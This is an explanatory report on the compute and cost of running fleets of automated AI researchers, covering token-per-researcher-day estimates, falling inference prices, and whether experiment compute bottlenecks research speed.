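Kimi K3 is a more realistic choice than K2.6 for automated research because it is more capable. It uses about 103 billion parameters per token, 3.2 times as many as K2.6, and its weights take up about three times as much memory. A copy should therefore need roughly three times the hardware when prompts are short. The gap should narrow with long prompts, because only 24 of K3's 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The others compress earlier text into a summary of fixed size. Based on AMD's figures, K3 needs about 1.8 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens of context, compared with 4.5 for K2.6. In practice K3 needs somewhat more, because the software has to save those summaries at intervals to be able to reuse them.

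Early measurements were much worse than this suggests. In SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark in August, K3 processed 8,047 tokens a second per GB300 chip while giving each user 50 tokens a second. The median request in the recordings is about 142,500 tokens, so a chip could complete one every 18 seconds. A copy that writes 444 tokens at that speed and then waits 3.84 seconds for a tool would make a new request about every 13 seconds, so by this report's calculation each copy would need about 1.4 chips. A small fleet would need 140 chips, a medium one 14,000, and a large one 1.4 million, which is almost as many GB300s as Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

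This estimate could easily be several times too high. It combines medians, but real sessions include some pauses of several minutes, when the chips could serve other copies. It also assumes that the benchmark counts reused context in its throughput, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* does. If the benchmark doesn't, a chip could run far more copies. K3 had also been public for less than four weeks, so its software was still improving quickly. But if the estimate is even roughly right, the third premise applies to medium fleets as well as large ones when the copies run the biggest open models with long contexts. With K2.6, a medium fleet needed at most a few thousand chips.

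Running each copy faster also reduces the number of copies a chip can run. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* gives 6,234 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 30 tokens a second, but only 1,247 when each gets 150. Making every copy five times faster therefore cuts each chip's output to a fifth and the number of copies it can run to about one twenty-fifth, ignoring time spent waiting for tools. The chips that run 10,000 fast copies could run about 250,000 slow ones and do five times as much work in total. An actor with few chips would normally choose slow copies, but one with chips to spare can use fast copies for research that has to proceed one step at a time, where extra copies would not help.

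## How much computing one AI researcher uses in a day

A count of copies shows how many tasks a set of chips can work on at once, but not how much research gets done. One copy might finish a day's human work in an hour, while another spends all night on a wrong approach. To convert copies into researchers, analysts estimate how many tokens a model needs to do one researcher-day of work, and then divide:

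workforce = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens per researcher-day

At 35 tokens a second, the speed assumed in the earlier fleet calculations, a copy of the model that never paused would write about 3 million tokens in 24 hours. That would match the output of one researcher if one researcher's daily work takes 3 million tokens, or ten researchers if it takes 300,000.

No model capable of AI research is public, so nobody can yet measure how many tokens such a model would need to do a day of one researcher's work. The published estimates are instead based on other quantities, such as the speed of human thought or the number of tokens today's models use on shorter tasks.

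### The published estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run with GPT-5. It calculated tokens per day in two ways, first from computing capacity and then from usage. OpenAI had around 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day at realistic efficiency. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT was sending about 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each, plus another 25% for customers who connect their own software to the model, the total is 20 trillion. Epoch AI's median estimate was 19 trillion.

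Epoch AI also used two methods to estimate tokens per researcher-day, and they gave very different results. The first is based on the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI would have the equivalent of 80 million workers. But a token from GPT-5 may be worth less than a token of human thought. The second method therefore uses METR's timed software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. A full day's work then takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. This estimate applies only to tasks that GPT-5 could do.

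Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) used the same formula in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, dividing 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day to get 20 million researchers. The 500,000 is the average number of tokens that models wrote in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research tasks. It equals a researcher-day only if the models achieved as much in those runs as a person would in a day, which is doubtful for the models of the time. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million researchers.

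The table compares the three conversions. The last column is this report's calculation for a small fleet at 3 million tokens per copy per day.

| Basis of the conversion | Tokens per researcher-day | OpenAI's workforce | Researcher-days per day from 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed | 240,000 | 80 million | about 1,300 |
| Runs of up to eight hours on AI research tasks | 500,000 | 20 million | about 600 |
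| Timed software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million | about 40 to 400 |

Almost all of the disagreement comes from the second column, tokens per researcher-day, where the figures differ by a factor of 33. The central estimates of OpenAI's daily output, 10 and 19 trillion tokens, differ by less than a factor of two. An older method doesn't use tokens and instead divides computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, 10¹⁵ operations a second. Epoch AI notes that this would give OpenAI only about 100,000 workers.

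Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of 100 million automated researchers is near the top of these ranges, but he based it on the much larger stock of chips he expected later in the decade.

Another assumption that raises the estimates is that OpenAI would use all its inference chips to run AI researchers, leaving none for customers. If it used only 6% of its total stock of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers would fall to about 1 million, by this report's calculation.

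An estimate of the workforce based on hardware counts every token the chips process, whether the model reads it or writes it, and agents read far more than they write. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, most of the input was already in memory, but the chips still had to process roughly 30 new tokens for each one they wrote. If the figure for a researcher-day includes only written tokens, the estimated workforce could be up to 30 times too large for work of this kind. The true error is probably much smaller, because chips read prompts more efficiently than they write answers.

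### More copies or faster copies

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might come to automate its own development. In its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to run about 1 million copies of an AI researcher at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. The share is that low because Dean expects researchers to be plentiful by then and computing power for experiments to be scarce.

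The supplement's detailed table has lower numbers for the same quarter, 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each. By this report's calculation, they would write 22 trillion tokens a day in total, a little more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of OpenAI in 2025. That is equivalent to about 45 million researchers if each uses 500,000 tokens a day, or under 3 million if each uses 8 million tokens.

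The workforce formula would give the same answer for 6 million copies at 43 tokens a second, but the two fleets are quite different for research. Suppose a project takes 100 researcher-days and each day's work depends on the results of the day before. Copies that do one researcher-day of work per day need 100 days to finish it, however many of them there are. A copy 50 times as fast needs two days. Slow copies are well suited to work such as fixing a hundred unrelated bugs, because a hundred of them can each fix one at the same time.

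As in the tests of Kimi K3, running each copy faster reduces total output. In an example from Dean, 1,000 hypothetical 2027 inference chips can run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Together, the faster copies produce only about a fifteenth as many tokens.

Dean's "fifty times human speed" compares how fast models and people produce words. By that measure, a model producing 430 tokens a second is about 30 times as fast as a person. But a copy running at that rate writes 1.5 million tokens an hour, and GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work. The copy would therefore work at 1.5 to 15 times human speed, unless future models use fewer tokens for the same work.

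### What OpenAI's researchers actually use

Since September 2026, some data on actual usage has been available to compare with the estimates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, and the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Both figures are at the API prices OpenAI charges outside customers for tokens.

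These amounts have grown fast. The investor Tunguz points out that the median was $14 a day in late March, so it rose more than 40-fold in under five months. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). By November, the top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

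OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the November sequel, measures agent use relative to labour costs. Epoch AI puts the cost of a software engineer at $50 to $100 an hour, or $400 to $800 for an eight-hour day. By that rough comparison, the median researcher's agents in August cost about as much as one engineer, and those of a researcher at the 90th percentile cost about as much as ten. OpenAI presumably pays its own researchers far more than that, so the agents would cost less relative to a researcher's pay.

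OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. It calculated agent-workdays by adding up the running time of all agents and dividing by eight hours. Agents therefore ran for about 25 hours in total per human workday, roughly the equivalent of one agent running around the clock. Tunguz asks whether the apparent threefold gain simply reflects a machine working 24 hours while a person works eight.

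The Rundown AI notes that the 3.1 figure measures how long agents run, not how much useful research they produce, so it isn't the size of a workforce. People also still direct the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

#### The cost of an agent's workday

The two percentiles set a minimum for average spending. If the top tenth of researchers each use at least $7,000 a day and the next four-tenths at least $600, the average across all researchers is at least $940 a day, even if the other half use nothing. Dividing by 3.1 gives at least $300 per agent-workday. This calculation is this report's own and assumes that OpenAI's figures for spending and running time cover the same people and days.

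In an Anthropic safety research project in April, nine agents worked a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That comes to about $22.50 an hour for each agent, or $180 for eight hours. The total may include the cost of running the agents' experiments.

The workforce estimates imply much smaller amounts. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, Epoch AI's 0.8 to 8 million tokens would cost $8 to $80, and Chan and colleagues' 500,000 would cost $5. Some of the gap comes from the cost of reading long contexts, and some may come from newer models with higher prices. An agent may also do more than one researcher-day of work in eight hours, or waste much of its effort. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the estimates understate how much computing serious research takes.

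As a rough estimate, suppose a researcher-day costs $300, which would buy 30 million output tokens at GPT-5's price. Dividing 19 trillion by 30 million gives a workforce of around 630,000, not far above the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. A workforce in the hundreds of thousands or low millions therefore seems more plausible for OpenAI's 2025 chips than one of 20 million or 80 million, even if every inference chip were used for research.

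A more direct approach would compare what people and agents spend to get the same result. METR (2026) proposes an "expenditure horizon" for this, the budget above which people become more cost-effective than agents, counting tokens, experiments and labour. Its first example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent using $600 of inference a day would have to find such an improvement about every four days to match that, not counting the cost of experiments.

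Companies could also publish more. Chan and colleagues want to know how AI developers divide research spending among people, experiments and inference. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes letting the public track how developers allocate computing power.

### A year's bill for a fleet

OpenAI's figures give a rough price for a fleet of AI researchers. The table uses one OpenAI researcher's daily inference as the estimate for one automated researcher. Tunguz reports that the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel, though presumably not all day. The $600 median is a reasonable figure for a single agent running continuously, since it is close to the $540 cost of running one of Anthropic's agents for 24 hours.

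The figures in the open-weight rows are based on an assumed 8 million output tokens per agent per day, the top of Epoch AI's range, and exclude input charges. They use two prices from earlier in the report: the $15 per million output tokens that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3, and the $1.84 median for open-weight models. All annual totals are this report's calculations for 365 days.

| Daily rate per agent | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
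|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (OpenAI median, August) | $22 million | $2.2 billion | $219 billion |
| $7,000 (OpenAI 90th percentile, August) | $256 million | $26 billion | $2.6 trillion |
| $120 (Kimi K3) | $4.4 million | $438 million | $44 billion |
| $15 (median open-weight price) | $0.5 million | $54 million | $5.4 billion |

At the median rate, a small fleet costs about as much as a well-funded start-up might spend in a year, and only large companies and states can afford a medium one. At the November maximum of $23,000 per agent per day, even 100 agents would cost $840 million a year.

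The table shows a smaller bill for Kimi K3 only because it assumes that each agent uses fewer tokens. K3's price per output token is higher than GPT-5's was, so if agents running K3 used as many tokens as OpenAI's do, the bill might be about as large. The cheaper open-weight models would save money even then, but they are less capable and may need more attempts.

The open-weight rows also leave out input tokens, so they are best taken as the low end for agents that work with long contexts. In the SemiAnalysis recordings, agents read about 320 tokens for every one they wrote. At that ratio, counting input would double the estimate even if an input token took only a 320th as much computing as an output token.

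### List prices and the cost of owning chips

API prices are a poor guide to what a fleet of agents costs its owner. OpenAI's prices also have to help pay for training, staff and chips that sit idle when demand is low, and they may include a profit. When its own researchers use an agent, the company pays only for running the chips. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI has not disclosed that internal cost.

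Someone who owns chips and downloads a model is in a similar position, and didn't pay for the training either. Dean puts the cost of owning an Nvidia H200 at $40,000, or $10,000 a year if the chip lasts four years. In the AA-AgentPerf test, an H200 ran 1.4 agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro. By this report's calculation, each agent would cost about $20 a day, so 100 agents would cost $0.7 million a year and 10,000 would cost $71 million. At OpenAI's median rate, the same numbers of agents would cost about 30 times as much.

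The agents in that test used a weaker model and wrote at most 2.6 million tokens a day each, so not all of the difference is a saving. But a GB300 ran 41 times as many agents and costs far less than 41 times as much. An owner who keeps modern chips running day and night could therefore run a medium fleet for far less than the $2.2 billion in the table. If the chips are idle half the time, each agent costs twice as much.

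Besides spending money on chips, an owner who uses them to run AI researchers gives up whatever else they could do at the time. For OpenAI, an extra agent might mean fewer tokens to sell to customers or fewer experiments. Chips can move readily between uses. In August, when new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models, the computing power allocated to training experiments with those models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models. A group that buys chips only for its own research doesn't give up sales, but each chip it uses to run another copy of an AI researcher is unavailable for testing the copies' ideas.

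## The falling cost of a fixed level of ability

The yearly costs of a medium fleet in the last section use 2025 or 2026 prices. Those prices change so fast that a start-up might be able to afford a fleet that only large companies could afford two years earlier. But "the cost of AI" can mean three different quantities, which have moved in different directions.

The price of a token is what a provider charges for a unit of text. The cost of a fixed level of ability is the least a user can pay to get a given result, such as a certain score on a test, with any model. The cost of the best model is what a user pays to get the highest score possible at the time.

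Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example in which the number of tokens fell while the price per token rose. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 achieved the same score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the total cost. Since the number of tokens fell almost ninefold and the cost only threefold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much.

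### Measured rates of decline

The most careful measurement comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, using the cheapest provider of each model. They then multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's test runs. This gives the cost of the whole test, so a model with cheap tokens doesn't look like a bargain if it needs a great many of them. Finally, they fitted this equation:

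log(cost of test) = *a* + *b* × log(score ÷ (1 − score)) + *c* × years

The coefficient *c* measures how the cost of reaching a fixed score changes each year. If *c* is −1.67, for example, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, every year.

The main results cover only best-value models, those that no earlier model beat on both score and price. The table gives the factor by which costs fell each year, with 90% confidence intervals.

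| Test | All best-value models | Open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | too few models |

Software repair is the closest of the three to AI research, but it has the weakest data, and its estimate is based on 13 data points. A factor below 1 would mean that costs rose.

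Buyers also have to keep switching to the best-value model to benefit. Across all open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, including those that were poor value, costs fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year. The rate also varied with ability, from 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA-Diamond scores to only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A research-capable model would start in the highest band, which is a reason to expect its cost to fall quickly at first.

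Other estimates are similar or lower. Epoch AI puts the overall decline very roughly at a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Mozilla found that the price per token of the cheapest model about as good as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 60 in 45 months, or about 3 a year. Epoch AI's earlier *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimated that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Epoch AI now considers that poor evidence for the cost of a fixed ability, because it doesn't account for models that reason at length before answering.

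All these figures could overstate how much the cost of research has fallen. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one's answers. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but seem more brittle elsewhere. Models below a certain size also probably can't be good general agents, however developers train them.

### Why the cost falls

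Gundlach and colleagues separate the causes by comparing groups of models. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. If costs fall faster for all models than for open-weight ones, the difference is probably due to competition, which forces closed developers to cut their margins. For chips, they assume that the same computing gets 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1.43. What remains is due to better software and better models. On GPQA-Diamond, the yearly factors are:

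5.3 ≈ 1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (cheaper chips) × 3.2 (software and models)

On the mathematics test, competition accounts for a factor of about 2.5, and software and models for 3.3. The factor for chips may be slightly too high, because the title of the Epoch AI study behind it gives a 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar. That would be a factor of 1.3 and would raise the factor for software and models to about 3.5.

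Nobody seems to have measured how much of that remainder comes from serving software and how much from smaller models, but both clearly contribute. Speculative decoding and better storage of context make each token cheaper, while distillation lets a smaller model handle tasks that would otherwise need a larger one. Developers also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

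For someone who already owns chips, better software and models cut the cost of a fixed level of ability by a factor of about 3 a year, but they have to buy new chips to benefit from cheaper hardware. Someone who pays a host to run an open-weight model benefits from both the better software and models and the cheaper hardware, so their cost falls by a factor of about 4.6 a year. Neither benefits from lower margins at OpenAI or Anthropic.

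### Ord's case that costs are rising

Toby Ord argues in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that the newest agents are getting more expensive to use. He calculated an hourly rate for each model by dividing the cost of running it on a task by the time a person would need to do it. On a chart that METR published with its results for GPT-5, that model cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks. On two-hour tasks it cost $120 an hour, the same as the human engineers on the chart. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly rates.

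Ord calls this moderate evidence and lists several weaknesses. The chart included few models, and METR had apparently estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from o1's, so the true costs could be several times lower.

Epoch AI wrote its February article in reply to a related argument by Ord about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Ord thinks this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, users pay more every time they run the model, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its users. Epoch AI agrees that the first users of a new ability may pay a lot, but doubts that the price will stay high. In its example, which assumes the fastest rate of decline, a task that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

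The two positions are mostly compatible. Ord compared models that were all among the best when they came out, and so measured the cost of the best model, while Epoch AI measured the cost of a fixed ability. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends in the same data. The cost of a given score fell, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, though that range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test.

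Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that inference costs rise partly because models are completing larger tasks. An agent that costs ten times as much and does ten times as much work is no more expensive relative to a human researcher doing the same work.

### Prices in late 2026

The table lists what developers charged for output tokens in 2026. The earlier calculation of a fleet's cost used the Kimi K3 price and the open-weight median.

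| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | closed | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | closed | $40 |
| Kimi K3 | open | $15 |
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | $10 |
| Kimi K2.6 (May) | open | $4 |
| Median open-weight model (November) | open | $1.84 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | $0.50 |

Open-weight models are much cheaper than the best closed ones, but OpenAI sells its smallest GPT-6 model for less than the median open-weight price. The price of OpenAI's best model rose from $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about $30 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and then to $50 for Astra. OpenAI says that it trained Astra to finish tasks in fewer tokens, so the cost per task should have risen less than the price. Anthropic's prices fell. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June at $50, less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a further cut to $40.

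For research agents, the price of stored input may matter more than the price of output. At list prices, the median request in SemiAnalysis's recordings of coding agents, with 91% of its input already stored, would cost about 15 cents with Fable 5.2 and 28 cents with Astra. These figures are this report's calculations and leave out any charge for storing new context. Stored input costs five times as much with Astra as with Fable 5.2, while output tokens cost only 25% more.

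Epoch AI found that a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that costs under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It said the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. Mozilla's finding that the best model on one graphics chip scored 23 points below the leader is another reason for caution. A single card can give its owner access to a good model, but it is far from enough to run a fleet of them.

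### From $100 million to $1 million

Suppose a medium fleet of 10,000 copies costs $100 million a year when the first research-capable open-weight model comes out. That is $27 per copy per day, towards the lower end of the estimates in the last section. If the owner keeps the same number of copies at the same level of ability, the wait for a lower bill is:

months = 12 × log(first cost ÷ later cost) ÷ log(yearly factor)

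The slow rate here is a factor of 3 a year, which matches both Mozilla's figure and the gains from software and models alone. The fast rate is a factor of 10 a year, the top of Epoch AI's range.

| Yearly fall in cost | Fleet costs $10 million | Fleet costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | after 25 months | after 50 months |
| 10-fold | after 12 months | after 24 months |

Nobody has counted the organisations that would spend such sums on AI research, so it is hard to say how many more actors could afford the fleet at each step. Company sizes roughly follow a power law, in which dividing a size threshold by ten multiplies the number of companies above it by about ten. If research budgets follow the same pattern, about ten times as many actors can afford the fleet after each tenfold fall in cost. For illustration, if 100 organisations could pay $100 million, about 1,000 could pay $10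 million and 10,000 could pay $1 million.

Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers may use up to $300 of tokens a day. At that limit, over 250 working days, a sizeable department of 133 engineers would spend $10 million, and a single team of 13 would spend $1 million. Many ordinary technology companies and some university laboratories could therefore afford a medium fleet at $1 million.

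This falling cost is a serious problem for the third premise, that running many copies takes more chips than most holders of the weights have. For any fixed level of ability, the premise stops being true of medium-sized fleets within a few years. The argument then depends on whether a fleet is still worth having by the time it is cheap.

### Whether late entrants repeat finished work

The leading models keep improving while the cost of a fixed level of ability falls tenfold. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Even if the cost falls at the fast rate, an actor who waits for the $10 million fleet will be about 14 points behind, roughly the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September 2026. At the slow rate, the gap is about 29 points.

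Running more copies of the old model may not make up for this. A note by METR (2026) on ways to measure ability defines the cost of a fixed score as the least spending with which a model reaches it. Some scores have no such cost, because the model fails at any level of spending. METR sees some reason to think that new models mostly add results that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. If so, the late entrant's 10,000 copies would be cheap but unable to do the work that mattered most by that time.

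An actor can instead upgrade whenever a better open-weight model comes out, but the cost of using the best model doesn't fall in the same way. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6 in May and $15 for Kimi K3 in July. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on computing is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. A competitor whose budget stays the same would fall behind them even if it always had the newest open-weight model.

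In a race, a newcomer benefits mainly from the fall in cost during the capability lag. If open-weight models trail by half a year, the cost of the leader's original ability will have fallen by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2 by the time an open equivalent appears. A fleet that cost the leader $100 million would then cost the newcomer between $32 million and $58 million. This lets a few more competitors enter, but far fewer than a hundredfold fall would.

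The objection is weaker for groups that are not racing the leaders. Closed laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so a group that rediscovers a method two years late still gains something. A state that wants its own capable model, or a criminal group that wants better hacking tools, may be satisfied with what the leaders could do in 2026. A high initial cost only delays such groups until they can afford a fleet.

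### Demand for tokens

These rates of decline come from years when the supply of computing grew quickly, and they may not continue if demand grows faster than supply. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. That matches the growth in the total arithmetic speed of installed chips, which sets the long-run limit because it was growing more slowly than their total memory bandwidth, at 4.1-fold a year. Meanwhile, the number of tokens Google processed had grown about tenfold in a year, and the total for all providers was estimated to have grown by about the same factor.

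A more recent figure narrows the gap. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity for agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. That is still less than half the growth in demand, but the comparison is rough because token counts mix small models with large ones and some of the growth came from lower token prices. If prices rose, many users would switch to smaller models or use fewer tokens.

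Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models, while everyday users move to small ones that keep improving. This would make a research fleet more expensive to rent, since research needs the large models. The only clear sign of this so far came on 16 August, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6. Mozilla calls this the first increase in list prices for an open model. By this report's calculation, one such increase would cancel 4 to 8 months of price decline at the fast rate, or 9 to 17 months at the slow rate. But prices were not rising everywhere, as Anthropic cut the price of its best public model a few months later.

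A medium fleet would also use a very small share of the available chips. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with frontier models, or billions with efficient open ones. Ten thousand copies are at most 0.03% of the frontier-model total, so a shortage would affect the price their owner pays for chips much more than the owner's ability to get them. A fleet of a million could take up as much as 3%, and its owner would be bidding against the companies whose demand had caused the shortage.

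## Computing power for experiments as a separate limit

A group that can run 10,000 AI researchers for $1 million a year still has to test their ideas. The last of the five premises was that this takes chips beyond those that run the researchers. If so, small holders of open weights could use cheap inference to generate plenty of ideas but be unable to test most of them.

### How companies divide their chips

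Companies have to divide their chips between running AI researchers, doing experiments and serving customers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute going to inference for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but the announcement doesn't give the July figure.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In 10 of the interviews, researchers described a conflict between using scarce chips for a company's own research and using them to serve customers. A former employee of a leading AI company suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries, and expected companies to keep models that can do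 researchers' work to themselves.

AI companies use most of their research computing power for work other than the final training run, which produces the weights they release. Before that run, they experiment with models of various sizes, generate synthetic training data and train models that never leave the company. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, but that estimate covered only one company in one year. Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and disclosed what they spent. Denain and Wu (2026) compared those sums with the estimated cost of training the companies' released models in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

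| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share is the least certain. About 40% of its estimated training cost comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%. The shares are also based on spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

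Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, about 5% of the total went to final runs and 45% to experiments and other research. Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics, reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D took about 60%. Its figures put R&D at nearly 80% for MiniMax and about 95% for Z.ai, which had far fewer users to serve.

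A holder of open weights who has no customers can use all its chips for research. This halves its disadvantage against a company that divides its chips as OpenAI did, but the differences in the number of chips are much larger than a factor of two.

### A formula for two inputs

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to AI research, it is:

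*Y* = [*α* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

*Y* is the speed of research, *K* is experiment compute and *L* is the amount of research labour by people or AI systems. All three equal 1 at today's levels. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter relative to labour, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution is *σ* = 1/(1 − *ρ*). When *σ* is above 1, labour and experiments are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. When *σ* is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research however much there is of the other.

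Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, uses the formula to find how fast research could go with unlimited AI labour and no new chips. Suppose that *K* stays at 1, both inputs have a weight of 0.5, and *ρ* is −0.2. The labour term is then 0.5 × *L*^−0.2, which shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. Only the experiment term remains:

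highest possible *Y* = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 0.5^−5 = 32

Research could therefore become at most 32 times as fast as today, even with an infinite number of AI researchers. The table shows how much this cap depends on *ρ*. It also gives this report's calculations of the speed with 900 times today's labour, an amount that Forethought asked AI researchers about in interviews.

| *ρ* | *σ* | Speed with 900 times the labour | Cap with unlimited labour |
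|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | none |

The cap is also sensitive to the weights, which Davidson assumes are equal. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the weight on each input equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. Giving computing the remaining two-thirds as its weight would lower the cap at *ρ* = −0.2 from 32 to under 8, by this report's calculation.

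The formula also shows how much a small holder gains when inference takes less computing power. Suppose that running a copy takes a tenth as much computing power as before, while experiments take the same amount. With equal weights and *ρ* = −0.2, the holder's research becomes only 2.8 times as fast, even if the holder moves some of its chips from running copies to experiments.

### What the data from four companies show

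Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate *σ* for AI research. They put the formula inside a larger equation for progress in algorithms:

improvement in *A* per year = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *Y*^*λ*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *φ* determines whether better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and *λ* is the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel. If *σ* is below 1, *Y* has a cap, so AI labour alone can produce explosive progress only if *φ* is above 1. Whitfill and Wu find a *φ* above 1 implausible, because human researchers would then be enough to cause explosive progress without AI.

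The estimate of *σ* comes from how companies responded as computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. A company that can replace labour with computing should use far more computing per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should keep the ratio about the same. In the equation used for the estimate, *σ* is the percentage by which computing per employee rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing.

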